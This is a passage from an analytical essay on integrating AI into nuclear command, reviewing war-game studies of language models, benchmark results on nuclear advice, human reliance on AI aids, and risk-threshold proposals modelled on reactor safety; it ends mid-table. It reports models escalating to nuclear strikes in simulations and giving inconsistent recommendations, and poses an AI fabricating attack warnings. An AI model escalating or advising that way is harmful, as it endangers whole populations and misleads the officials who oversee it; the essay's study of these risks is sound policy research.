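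The explanation comes from bargaining theory. A leader who attacks a nuclear-armed alliance can expect to be attacked in return, so the other side has reason to think the leader will back out at the last moment. Handing the decision to a machine makes the threat believable because the leader can no longer back out, but that same loss of control could turn a false alarm into a war. The government that automates its weapons gains all of the bargaining advantage, while every country within reach shares the risk of an accident.

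This gives governments a reason to remove the human regardless of how well machines judge warnings. It overlaps with the argument for an American dead hand, but that proposal was meant to deter an attack, while Russia in this scenario uses automation to keep what it has seized.

The effect appeared only in limited circumstances, and a survey cannot show what members of parliament would do if their own cities were at risk. Respondents also learned about the automation from the researchers and had no reason to doubt it. In a real crisis, the threatened government would have to judge whether the machine existed, and outsiders can hardly inspect such software. A government might therefore bluff about having automated its weapons. It might also hesitate to give up its own power to stop a war, a possibility the experiment did not test.

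The promises of human control look more useful here than against false alarms. A government that has publicly promised to keep people in charge of the launch decision, as the United States and China did in Lima, will find it harder to make such threats.

### From players to advisers

Researchers first tested language models in this field with war games. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had models run invented nations. Most of the models escalated. Some fell into arms races, and in rare cases models used nuclear weapons. The escalation was sudden and followed no reliable pattern. Those models are now several generations old, so the study's figures are weak evidence about current ones, but later studies have found the same unpredictability.

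A model that escalates in a war game is more worrying if people in the same position would not escalate. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared national-security experts with language models in the same war game, a crisis between the United States and China played over two moves. Players chose from 21 actions, none of them nuclear. The experts and the models agreed on about half of the actions and differed systematically on the rest.

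In this study, the models' aggressiveness and the number of actions they chose depended on whether the researchers had them simulate a discussion among the players or simply state what the team would do. The claim that models are more aggressive than experts, for which other papers sometimes cite the study, therefore depends on the set-up. The simulated discussions contained little real exchange between players, and the models could not reproduce the effects of a player's background or personal preferences. A general who used a model to rehearse a meeting of advisers would therefore probably miss the disagreements that make such meetings useful.

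### What the 95% figure counts

The most widely quoted number in this research comes from *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. They played 21 games with a total of 329 turns. In each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intended action and then chose an action, which could differ from the announced one.

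They chose from a list of 30 actions that ran from complete surrender to an attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The models saw only descriptions of the actions. Payne gave each a hidden score:

- 125 for announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration
- 450 for a tactical nuclear strike on a military target
- 850 for targeting major cities and demanding surrender
- 1,000 for full-scale nuclear war

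King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) uses the 95% figure for two different results. The headline refers to signalling, which the text says both sides did in 95% of games. Further down, Payne says that 95% of games "saw tactical nuclear use". Both statements appear in the paper, and both correspond to 20 of 21 games. A reader who sees only "95%" cannot tell whether the models threatened to use nuclear weapons or used them.

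The second count is also broader than it sounds. It covers every action with a score of 450 or more, including two threats: targeting cities (850) and preparing a last-chance strike (950). Payne mentions three occasions when a player made such a threat and nobody had yet used a nuclear weapon. The share of games with an actual nuclear strike may therefore be below 95%.

It is a share of games, not of decisions. One such action by either side, at any point in a game of up to 40 turns, was enough. The models made about 650 choices in the whole tournament. Only 28 choices of 450 or more had another turn after them, and any others came on the last turn of a game. Counting each model separately also gives lower figures:

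| Model | Signalling or higher (125+) | 450 or higher | 850 or higher | Full-scale war (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column also needs a correction. Payne's program sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one to imitate the confusion of war. Both of GPT-5.2's full-scale wars happened this way, after it had chosen actions scored at 725 and 950. Only Gemini chose full-scale war deliberately, and it did so once.

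These are still high rates of nuclear use, and the rules of the game explain part of them. The side that took the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions, and a large enough lead won the game outright. The scenarios told players that they would lose their allies or their regime if they backed down. One said that "the side that strikes first will likely survive and dominate". A model that escalated under those instructions was playing the game well. But the rules don't fully explain why no model ever chose any of the eight concessions on the list, even a symbolic one, even when it was losing.

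GPT-5.2 seemed to behave very differently when games had a deadline. Without one, it reached a score of 450 in 17% of games and lost all four matches against the other models. With one, it reached 450 in every game and won six of eight matches. But the scenarios with deadlines also had different stories, including a coming nuclear attack and the overthrow of the government. Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story.

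In the scenario closest to a nuclear warning, the models were told that the enemy was preparing a massive first strike and might launch within hours. In one game, Gemini accepted the warning and chose full-scale war by the fourth turn. In another, Claude began by returning its forces to their original positions. It wrote that confidence in the intelligence was only moderate and that acting on a mistaken warning could cause the war it was meant to prevent. Two games are far too few to rank the models, but they show that a military could get opposite advice on the same warning depending on which company's product it had bought.

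Payne argues that the models lack the taboo that has kept people from using nuclear weapons since 1945. The study has no human group for comparison, and surveys suggest that many people would approve of using nuclear weapons. Scientific American describes a 2017 experiment in which Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked people whether they would use a nuclear weapon against Iran to save 20,000 American troops. About 56% approved a strike that would kill 100,000 Iranians, and about 48% approved one that would kill two million. The respondents imagined a war against a country that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, so their answers are not a baseline for Payne's games either. It remains unknown whether models are more willing than experienced officials to use nuclear weapons.

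### The same question asked again

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested models in a role closer to advising a staff officer, where there is no game to win. Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI wrote 151 short scenarios and asked eight models to recommend a course of action for a named country. Half of the scenarios concerned escalation and offered five options: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, and using nuclear force. The team put every question to every model five times and collected about 380,000 answers.

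Every model recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers on escalation, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8% to 22% depending on the model. GPT-5.2, which was tested in both studies, reached the level of nuclear strikes in 64% of its games in Payne's tournament but hardly ever recommended nuclear use in this study. The two figures are not directly comparable, since one counts whole games and the other single answers. Even so, the contrast suggests that much of the nuclear use in Payne's tournament came from its rules and from escalation building up over many turns, rather than from a fixed preference in the model.

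For an adviser, the inconsistency is more troubling than the average. A model gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24% of them, it recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something non-nuclear in others. That share ranged from 13% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 42% for DeepSeek-V3.2. An officer who asked once would see one of those answers, with a fluent rationale, and would have no sign that asking again might have produced the other.

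Consistency is not the same as caution. Gemini gave the most consistent answers on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often, at 1.9%.

Changing the wording of a question affected the results less than changing the country in it. Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible. This raised the share of nuclear threats and strikes by about 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM-4.7, but did not change it significantly for the other five models. Averaged across the models, the share was 31% when the country was North Korea and 10% when it was the United States.

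Some of that difference may be realistic, because nuclear doctrines differ. But if the same pattern appeared when an analyst used a model to predict an adversary's next move, the analyst could overestimate how ready the adversary was to use nuclear weapons.

Jensen and colleagues cite other research with similar results. Touchent found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese instead of English. Shrivastava and colleagues found that rewording a military crisis prompt changed the models' decisions.

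The benchmark's multiple-choice questions leave out much of what governments do in a crisis, such as consulting allies or asking for more information. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a sample of the escalation questions, the models chose it 19% of the time, mostly to combine the listed options or attach conditions to them. No experts answered the same questions, so nobody knows whether officials would be more consistent than the models. The results apply only to the model versions tested, and newer ones may be steadier or fail in other ways.

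### A person receiving machine advice

The experiments with people give some support to keeping a human in the loop. When the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its answer only about 8% of the time, so a human check removed most of the errors the AI would otherwise have introduced. The earlier base-rate example assumed a person who confirms 1% of false alarms, which made a confirmed alarm 9% likely to be real. If that person confirmed false alarms at the cadets' rate, a confirmed alarm would be roughly 1% likely to be real. The cadets were identifying aircraft, not assessing missile warnings, so this shows only how sensitive the result is to the share of false alarms people confirm, which nobody has measured for nuclear crews.

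The AI's mistakes were also easier to catch in the aircraft task than they would be in a warning centre. Participants could check the answer by eye, and they gave their own judgement before hearing the AI's. An officer looking at a fused picture of an attack may never form a separate opinion, because the software's interpretation is the first thing on the screen. Reliance on wrong advice could then be much higher than 8%.

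Crews could therefore record their own reading of the satellite and radar data before seeing the AI's assessment. This fairly simple safeguard would use some seconds of a very short timeline, but it would preserve the independent evidence that makes a human check useful.

The model studies also suggest that software could put the same question to a model several times and show the officer how often the answers differed. This would give a useful warning when the model was inconsistent, but consistent answers would be only weak evidence that the model was right, since every run would share its faults.

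No experiment has tested trained nuclear personnel using a realistic AI aid that is sometimes wrong. The closest attempt is an undergraduate thesis, summarised in *AI-nuclear integration*, that put survey participants in a situation like Petrov's with an AI decision aid. The thesis reports evidence of automation bias, but survey participants have not spent years learning to recognise false alarms.

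A proper version would recruit missile-warning crews and the officers who brief leaders, and run them through simulated alerts on the equipment they normally use. Some crews would work without AI, while others would have an aid that was reliable for weeks before it failed. The researchers would vary whether crews could see the original sensor data, how much time they had, and whether the news that day suggested a crisis. They would count the false warnings crews passed on and the real ones crews rejected, and measure how long crews took. They would also need to test the whole chain of conferences, because a later officer may catch an error that an earlier one accepted, or may find it more convincing once several people have repeated it.

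Researchers would need about 300 independent trials without a mistake to show with 95% confidence that crews pass on fewer than one false warning in a hundred, and about 3,000 to show that they pass on fewer than one in a thousand. No military has many thousands of hours of crew time to spare, but even a few hundred trials would show whether the aid made crews noticeably better or worse.

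## Integration thresholds and structured risk assessment by experts

No military can run thousands of crew trials on every AI tool, so someone has to decide which tools need extensive testing, which need little, and which should be kept out of nuclear decisions. Several experts have proposed ways to make that choice separately for each use. Their proposals would set integration thresholds, which are limits on which AI systems a state may use for which nuclear functions, and with which safeguards. Human approval of a launch would be one of several safeguards.

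### The 2023 framework and the call for a moratorium

Saltini (2023) produced an early version in *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, a study for the European Leadership Network, a think tank. With funding from the US State Department, she brought together experts from the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France for confidential discussions and two tabletop exercises. In the simulated crises, many participants set the AI tools aside and went back to traditional systems for both data analysis and early warning. Younger participants tended to trust AI more. Participants also wanted separate warning systems that did not all depend on the same AI data.

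Saltini's framework covers two kinds of risk. Technological risk depends on how transparent a model is, how many kinds of task it can handle, how well it performs, how much it improves with more data and computing power, and how reliable it is. Integration risk depends on how much the system does without supervision and on where in NC3 a government puts it. She sorts the possible places into four grades:

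| Impact of a failure | Saltini's examples |
|---|---|
| Low | Monitoring system health, choosing communication paths, training |
| Moderate | Analysing sensor data, cyber defence, logistics |
| High | Suggesting courses of action in a crisis, identifying launch preparations, identifying targets |
| Very high | Autonomous retaliation |

Saltini did not assign points or say how to combine the grades, and left governments to develop a scoring system. Performance would be hard to score. She counts it among the technological risks because more capable models bring new dangers, but a missile detector that performs better also raises fewer false alarms. Governments would have to decide whether good performance adds or subtracts points.

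Saltini wanted the five powers to act before the system was finished. She called on them to stop putting the most advanced deep-learning models, especially large language models, into the parts of NC3 where a failure would do the most harm. In her report, this moratorium lasts until the models are "entirely interpretable" and their technological risks are solved. On the web page announcing the report, it ends sooner, once governments have agreed on a risk framework. In a commentary for the European Leadership Network, she widened the ban to all neural networks in critical NC3 systems until the technology is fully explainable.

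These versions would have very different effects. Diplomats could conceivably agree on a framework within a few years, but nobody may ever fully interpret a model with trillions of parameters. Saltini herself wrote in 2025 that no technique can make large models interpretable without some loss of performance. A ban on all neural networks would cover even small programs that sort radar tracks.

The five powers would find any version hard to accept because, as Saltini found, they all value AI for early warning and decision support. But French and Chinese experts considered the technology too immature for nuclear decisions, which might have made a pause easier to argue for in 2023. That argument gets weaker as models improve, even if they remain just as hard to interpret.

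### Three variables and a threshold

In 2025 Saltini reduced the framework to three variables:

- the model's technical properties, such as its reliability and its vulnerability to attack
- the function it serves, and how close that function is to a nuclear decision
- the degree of human control and redundancy around it

Unlike the earlier version, this one includes systems outside NC3, so an intelligence platform counts if its output could reach someone weighing nuclear options. It also gives credit for redundancy, meaning a second system that can do the job or expose the error when the first one fails. The 2023 grades measured only how much a system did by itself, although participants in the exercises had asked for independent checks.

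Saltini gives the example of a vision model used for intelligence or early warning. The risk is high if the model is opaque, vulnerable to hacking and prone to false detections, and nothing else checks it. If engineers largely fix the vulnerability to hacking and the false detections, and the model works alongside a redundant system, she thinks it could be beneficial.

Her threshold is that a failure of AI "should never result in catastrophic consequences". Later in the paper, she says that a failure must not even increase the risk of a catastrophe. Taken literally, the stricter wording would rule out almost every use of AI, since a maintenance program that overlooks a worn part raises the risk slightly. The looser wording also needs interpreting, because nearly any failure could contribute to a catastrophe if enough other things went wrong.

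A usable reading is that an AI failure must not be able to cause a catastrophe unless something else fails independently. Assessors can apply this to a real system by assuming that the AI has failed in the worst plausible way, then tracing what would stop the error. This does not settle how likely the other failure can be allowed to be. Saltini and Pan would settle that with the numerical limit on accidental launch they proposed in War on the Rocks.

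### Three uses

Saltini did not grade complete systems this way, so the details of the following cases are illustrative.

Predictive maintenance easily meets the threshold for integration. Software looks for patterns in readings such as temperature or voltage that tend to come before a breakdown, so that technicians can replace the part in time. The model can be small, and people have days to check its advice. Replacing a good part by mistake wastes some money, and a routine inspection should find any bad part the software misses.

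But this use is acceptable partly because the Air Force still inspects the equipment. The false alarm of June 1980 began with a single faulty chip. If the Air Force stopped inspecting such equipment because the software had done well for years, a missed fault could put false missile counts on a commander's screen, and only the crews would be left to catch the error. The model and its function would be the same, but the use would be much closer to the threshold.

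The risk also depends on what the software is allowed to change. In a paper included in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), Austin Long, a former deputy director on the Pentagon's Joint Staff, classes both predictive maintenance and routine updates of cryptographic keys as low-risk work for AI agents. But a maintenance program that only reads sensor data can at worst give bad advice, while an agent that can change the keys might leave crews unable to authenticate a genuine order.

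Early-warning fusion, in which a model combines infrared, radar and intelligence data into one assessment, does not meet the threshold for integration. The worst plausible failure is a false report of a mass attack, given with high confidence. If crews see only the combined assessment, they have no other data to check it against, and the last safeguard is someone's judgment that an attack makes no sense under the circumstances.

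Using the same model would pass if the crews also had a radar feed that bypasses it and were forbidden to report high confidence until radar confirmed the warning. A false picture from the model would then go no further unless the radar chain failed too. This safeguard adds delay, because in Blair's timeline ground radars pick up the missiles at least six minutes after crews must state their confidence. A second satellite with its own software would provide a check sooner, but sunlight could cause false alarms on both satellites.

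Requiring both chains to agree also makes it easier to miss a real attack. If each chain misses one attack in a hundred, and their misses are independent, the combined system misses about two in a hundred. Planners who worry most about the "always" half of the always/never rule would object to that increase.

One alternative is to check the model with a different kind of program. The American Nuclear Society's *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* describes a similar check in civil nuclear power, where rule-based software or physics models corroborate the AI's output. In a warning centre, such a program could reject tracks that no real missile could fly. It would not have caught the simulated attack of November 1979 if the simulated missiles followed realistic paths.

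Another option is to let several models vote. *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025), a Nuclear Threat Initiative study based on interviews with 32 specialists, suggests this for early warning. Suppose three models each wrongly detect an attack in 1% of tests, and the system raises an alarm only if at least two agree. If their mistakes are independent, the false-alarm rate falls to about 0.03%. If a tenth of each model's false alarms come from a flaw that all three share, the rate is about 0.12%, four times as high. Shared flaws are likely, because developers would have to train all three models on synthetic attack data.

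**Recommending strike options.** In a crisis, this tool would be used close to the launch decision. It might leave out the option of waiting, or understate how many people a strike would kill. A conference paper, *Devil on the Shoulder* (2026), suggests that AI decision support may push leaders towards aggression by speeding up decisions to use force. One specialist whom Shaw and colleagues interviewed worried that a polished, instantly generated briefing would make a president think subordinates had already applied their own judgement to it.

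An extra sensor cannot make this use acceptable, because no sensor can show that a recommendation is wrong. More time can help. If planners used the same software to draft options in peacetime, and officers spent months revising them, the officers would have more opportunity to catch an error before it reached the president. That might bring the tool under the threshold, since both its function and the degree of human control would have changed.

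Peacetime review helps only if it finds the errors. Long wrote for the February 2026 roundtable that machine-learning analysis of satellite images, already part of American targeting, had not produced risky results. He thought it might help prevent mistakes like the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Eighteen days after the roundtable, American missiles hit the school at Minab. Outdated records probably caused the strike, so it does not refute Long, but nobody had corrected those records in years of peacetime.

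### Criteria without a single score

Lin's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* offers five principles for governments. Humans remain the most important part of nuclear command. AI's risks depend on a country's whole nuclear posture. Governments should not count on international limits, because nobody could verify them. They can reduce the risks from their own AI by restraining themselves. AI can sometimes strengthen human control.

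Considering a country's nuclear posture fills a gap in Saltini's three variables. The same fusion software is more dangerous in a country that might launch its missiles on warning than in Britain, which keeps a missile submarine at sea so it can retaliate after an attack. Two honest assessors could therefore grade the same software differently in different countries.

Lin lists six conditions that make individual uses of AI less risky. He applies some of them to maintenance and to courses of action. The other entries in this table are judgements about how his conditions would apply.

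| Condition | Predictive maintenance | Early-warning fusion | Strike options in a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes cost little | Yes | No | No |
| Civilian industry does something similar | Yes | Partly | No |
| People have time to review the output | Yes | Minutes at most | Minutes at most |
| Facts can show whether the output was right | Yes | Partly | No |
| The system still works without the AI | Yes | Depends on the design | Yes, with printed options |
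| Someone can contain the worst failure | Usually | Depends on the design | Not after a launch order |

Lin warns against adding the conditions up into a score, because they measure different things. A tool that meets more of them is more likely to be a sensible use of AI, but meeting five does not make up for failing a sixth when that failure could start a war. This is a good argument against a points system, but it also means that a government could not publish a number and show that a tool fell below it.

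### An American framework

The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* is the most concrete plan for a single country. Five bodies would write the guidance: the Pentagon's offices for nuclear deterrence and for policy, Strategic Command, DARPA, and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after American warheads. Strategic Command and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office would then carry out the assessments.

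They would test how often a model confidently makes things up when given data like the data it would handle in service. They would watch operators use it while tired, distracted or under pressure. They would also stage attacks on the system to see how the software and its operators respond. These tests would come much closer than Saltini's desk-based grading to the experiment that nobody has run on nuclear crews. The framework would also cover warhead maintenance, where a poorly secured model could leak weapons data even if it plays no part in launch decisions.

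The memo would also add DARPA and the digital office to the Nuclear Weapons Council, where defence and energy officials approve military requirements and trade-offs. AI specialists could then object to a system before the military committed to it.

The memo does not estimate the cost of testing. It would probably be small compared with the $1.7 trillion or more that the memo gives for modernising American nuclear forces over 30 years, but crew time may be scarcer than money. The memo counts more than 200 components in NC3. If 20 of them used AI and each tool needed 300 crew trials, assessors would need 6,000 trials, and more after every major update. They would have to reserve such extensive testing for a few uses, which is a practical reason to grade the uses first.

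Independence is a weak point. Strategic Command understands the operational setting better than anyone, but it would be assessing tools it wanted to use, and the memo gives outside reviewers no role.

### Agreeing on a grade

Experts disagree about how risky AI would be in early warning. Long thinks an AI false alarm is a modest risk compared with a false alarm from today's semi-automated system. The Federation's memo places early warning among the uses with much higher stakes. Lin expects that an AI combining data from all the sensors would have mistaken the 1979 simulation for a real attack. A fusion tool could fall under two grades in Saltini's 2023 list, since it might analyse sensor data, which she grades moderate, and identify launch preparations, which she grades high.

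Long and the memo disagree partly because Long compares AI with existing equipment, while the memo compares AI used for warning with other military uses of AI. An AI warning system could be safer than the equipment it replaces and still be the most dangerous use of AI in the military. Assessors would need to report both comparisons, because a high-risk label might otherwise keep a more dangerous old system in service.

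Human control has no common scale either, because, as Su and colleagues describe, it has no agreed definition. An officer watching a screen might count as strong control to one assessor and almost none to another. Two teams could grade each system without seeing each other's results, and the military could treat it as high-risk until they agreed. Both teams could still be wrong, but one optimistic grade would not be enough for a system to avoid high-risk treatment.

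### Secret systems and changing models

In February 2026, the Federation of American Scientists held a roundtable with more than 60 people from government, industry, universities and think tanks. Participants said that policymakers often do not understand current models well enough to write precise rules, and that AI developers often do not know how nuclear operations work. Because many nuclear tools would be classified or cut off from outside networks, the roundtable report suggests new, secure ways for developers, operators and national laboratories to test them together.

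Security clearances would let a few outsiders inspect the real systems, but foreign governments would still see only what the assessing state chose to publish. Structured assessment can therefore make a country's own forces safer without doing much to reassure its rivals.

Assessments also go out of date. Participants called AI models "spiky", meaning very good at some tasks and unexpectedly poor at others, so an update that improves average performance may make a model worse at an important task. Performance can change while the software stays the same, for example because an adversary introduces a new missile. Crews may grow less careful, so assessors would have to retest the people using a tool even if nobody had changed its code.

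This complicates the Pentagon's planned space and missile threat software, because vendors who offer automated retraining will have an advantage, and a tool retrained weekly would become a new model each time. The military could freeze the approved version, run each proposed update through a fixed set of tests, and require a full assessment whenever the data, the function or the software's permissions changed. The software would then adapt somewhat more slowly to new threats.

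The roundtable report would require new testing, new review and fresh political authorisation before a support tool moves into a riskier role, a change it calls function creep. Long shows how gradual the change could be. American presidents have a binder of reference material for nuclear decisions, known as the Black Book. Officials might put it on a tablet, then add links to databases, then let software guess what the president wants to know, and finally let it recommend an attack. Reviewers should compare the tool with the version they first approved, because each step looks reasonable after the last and they could approve all of them if they considered only the newest.

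### Risks that belong to no single tool

Assessors must also decide which systems to examine. Shanahan wants them to examine conventional platforms, sensors, intelligence systems and information networks as well as NC3, including applications that seem unrelated to nuclear weapons. The chatbot behind the near-boarding of a Chinese ship in 2026, for example, would have seemed harmless if assessed as a drafting aid. But no government could scrutinize every office chatbot as closely as a missile-warning system.

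Sorting by function will get harder if the Pentagon combines nuclear and conventional command systems as planned. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* warns that misconfigured software meant mainly for conventional operations could then contribute to accidental nuclear use. A strict assessor would grade shared software by its most dangerous connection, which would be expensive and would give commanders a reason to keep the systems separate.

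Some of the dangers raised in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's interviews don't involve AI in a country's own forces. An adversary could use deepfakes to mislead a president, or commercial data to identify and harass missile crews. One specialist told Shaw and colleagues, "You don't have to touch a system to attack it." Their study reports a range of views, not a consensus, but this objection is sound. Even if a government graded all its own tools correctly, its leaders could still make what the study calls "good decisions based on bad information". Assessors would also have to test how well the people in the decision chain withstand deception, perhaps as part of the fail-safe reviews that Gryazin mentions.

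### Whether sorting makes integration easier

A list of acceptable uses can easily become a list of things to buy. The roundtable report recommends pursuing such uses in the near term, with experiments in maintenance, logistics, finding cyber vulnerabilities and sorting images. Each success would give the military more staff, suppliers and confidence for the next project. The Pentagon's "AI-first" strategy also treats adoption as a race, so officials who want a project approved may press for a lower risk grade.

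*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) points out that Cold War risk analysis produced accepted limits for nuclear and other dangerous systems, but governments have not agreed on comparable limits for AI. It calls for democratic debate about how much harm to human life is acceptable, and warns that weaker thresholds for AI could compromise national security. A nuclear framework borrowed from ordinary AI testing could compromise it in the same way. According to the roundtable report, nuclear uses will probably need much higher standards than generic AI frameworks provide.

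Refusing to sort uses by risk would not keep AI out of nuclear forces, however. According to the Federation's memo, early-warning sensors already use simpler forms of it. Without risk grades, a government would have no agreed reason to treat a maintenance program differently from one that advises on strikes. Sorting probably makes low-risk integration easier, and some of that integration would make nuclear forces safer. The danger is that the process eventually approves every use. Governments could tell legislators how many proposed uses the assessors had rejected while keeping the details secret. If the number stayed at zero for years, legislators would have good reason to doubt the process.

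None of these proposals names a government that has adopted such a framework. The closest American text, the 2024 law requiring positive human action to carry out a president's decision, contains no grades or tests. In March 2026 the Federation of American Scientists still listed a dedicated testing regime for nuclear-related AI as something to build. Saltini notes that 27 states and the European Union agreed in Seoul in May 2024 to work together on AI risk thresholds. China did not sign, and the summits in that series do not focus on military AI. Nuclear-armed states may well grade their own systems in secret, but then neither their citizens nor their adversaries can tell which uses they have ruled out.

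## A numerical limit on accidental launch, modelled on reactor safety

Saltini and Pan want governments to set a numerical limit on the overall risk of accidental launch, which grading each use of AI from low to high risk does not provide. States would first agree that AI in nuclear command must not increase the risk of nuclear use. They would then set a measurable limit, such as a risk of accidental launch below 1 in 10,000,000 a year. Each state would estimate the risk from its own combination of AI, older equipment and people. A human approval step would lower that estimate only to the extent that it was likely to stop mistakes. If the estimate exceeded the limit, the state would have to drop the riskiest uses of AI or strengthen the safeguards around them.

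They write "accidental", but the case they describe is mistaken use, in which a false warning leads to a strike. Anyone setting a working limit would have to specify whether it also covers malfunctions and unauthorised launches, since each adds to the total risk.

The goal and the limit can also conflict. Suppose a country's present risk is 1 in 100,000 a year and an AI filter would halve it. The filter would meet the goal, but the country's risk would still be 50 times the limit. A country starting at 1 in 100,000,000 could let AI raise its risk fivefold and stay within the limit.

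### How reactor regulators came to use numbers

Early American regulators imagined serious reactor accidents, made pessimistic assumptions about them and required equipment that could cope, but did not estimate how likely each accident was. In 1973 their staff suggested that a serious accident should happen less than once in a million years of reactor operation, but nobody could yet calculate whether a plant met that figure. The Reactor Safety Study provided the method two years later, according to *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a 2025 history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors in the United States.

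The study's method, probabilistic risk assessment, uses two kinds of diagram, both explained in the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023). An event tree starts from one fault and moves forward, branching at each safeguard depending on whether it works. A fault tree starts from the accident and works backward to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

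The NRC expanded its research on the method after March 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. Two official inquiries told the agency to explain more clearly what level of safety it was aiming for. It set trial goals in 1983 and adopted a final policy in 1986. Under the policy, people living near a plant should bear no significant additional risk. The NRC took this to mean that, for an average person within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents.

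Saltini and Pan use as their model a figure that was also in the 1986 policy, which said that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in 1,000,000 years of reactor operation. This precedent is weaker than they suggest. The NRC put the figure forward only "for further staff examination", and its staff then spent years trying to define a large release. They found that any definition would make the figure far stricter than the health goals it was supposed to serve, and the commissioners ended the work in 1993. In 1990 the commissioners had already decided that risk estimates were too uncertain to use such numbers as licensing requirements. Travers (2001), the agency's senior staff official, wrote in *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* that the policy "was not a regulation", though it influenced decisions such as when to require upgrades at existing plants.

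In a 1995 policy statement, the NRC committed to using risk assessment more widely. Its staff then developed guidelines for events at the plant itself. Severe core damage should happen less than once in 10,000 years, and a large early release of radioactive material less than once in 100,000. If a plant was above either figure, the NRC expected its owner to propose only changes that lowered that risk or left it the same. Saltini and Pan's goal conflicts with their limit, and a similar rule would resolve the conflict. A country over the limit could still adopt an AI filter that reduced its risk of accidental launch, but could not make changes that increased that risk.

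The agency has still not made its health goals binding. Its staff tried to write them into Part 53, a new licensing rule for reactors, but the commissioners rejected this in March 2024. NRC comments on the draft attribute the removal to the 1990 policy. *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Charts a Path Forward on Part 53*, published by the Breakthrough Institute, which advocates nuclear power, argues that no company could have complied because the health effects were too small to measure at a working plant. Under the final rule, which took effect in April 2026, applicants propose their own risk measures and targets (Campbell 2026, *Navigating Nuclear*), and the NRC decides whether to accept them.

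Saltini and Pan are therefore asking nuclear-armed states to accept a kind of limit that the NRC has repeatedly declined to impose on power companies. A government could instead use the number only as a guide for judging its own rules, but then it could keep a system that exceeded the limit.

They also do not explain why the limit should be 1 in 10,000,000. It looks strict by the NRC's standards for individual risk. Industry guidance endorsed by the NRC sets the goal for prompt deaths at a risk of 5 in 10,000,000 a year from each plant. If a country just met the launch limit, someone certain to die in a war that followed an accidental launch would face a fifth of that risk. But this comparison treats each person's risk separately, and a launch could kill millions of people at once. When the NRC's advisory committee drafted trial goals in 1980, it gave extra weight to rare accidents with many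 early deaths. The total risk also grows with the number of countries. Nine states that each just met the limit would together produce a launch about once in 1.1 million years.

### Parachutes and layers

The NRC explains performance-based rules with an example from skydiving. Such a rule could require every parachute to open above 5,000 feet and let each company choose a rip cord, an automatic device or something else, while a prescriptive rule would require the rip cord.

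The rule "keep a human in the loop" requires a particular part without setting how often that part has to work. Saltini and Pan prefer a performance-based rule, partly because nuclear-armed states will use AI in different ways and partly because new models will fail in ways that no list of required features anticipated. Reactor regulators faced a similar problem when companies began designing reactors for which many of the required features made no sense.

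Compliance with performance-based rules can be harder to check than the skydiving example suggests. An inspector can watch parachutes open, but nobody can watch a launch system for ten million years, so a state would have to show compliance almost entirely by calculation. This is one reason the NRC kept some prescriptive rules and the principle of defence in depth, layering safeguards so that one failure does not cause a disaster. Saltini and Pan want to apply that principle to nuclear command too. They concede that risk assessment deals poorly with human error, organisations and safety culture, but note that early regulators who relied on layers alone got poor results. Without risk estimates, engineers can easily add safeguards where there are already enough and miss places that have too few.

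Part 53 has a rule about layers of protection that would transfer well to nuclear command. In most of the accident scenarios it has to analyse, an applicant may not rely exclusively on a single engineered feature, a single human action or a single set of procedures, according to a law firm's summary, Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026). In nuclear command, the rule would prohibit any system in which one person's approval was the only protection against a false AI warning. Governments could adopt it now because it doesn't require them to estimate probabilities.

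The NRC also wanted protection split between preventing accidents and containing them. For some new designs, it added a second figure to the one for core damage, saying that containment should fail in no more than one in ten of those accidents. The agency's advisers feared that a plant might otherwise protect the core very well but have a poor containment building. Nuclear-armed states could split a launch limit in the same way, with one figure for how often a false warning may reach the leader and another for how often the leader may act on it. The first figure would be much easier to check, because false warnings have reached leaders, including Yeltsin in 1995, but no mistaken launch has ever happened.

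### One false report, two results

Saltini and Pan sketch an event tree without numbers that begins when an AI system fabricates threat data. The following version uses only invented numbers, to show how the calculation works. In it, an AI system produces one false report of an attack each year. A launch follows only if three safeguards all fail: a second sensor that should contradict the report, operators who should check the source data, and leaders who should doubt the warning.

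| Safeguard | How often it fails when independent | How often it fails when linked to the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Second sensor | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100, because it shares data with the AI |
| Operators | 1 in 100 | 3 in 10, because they defer to the AI |
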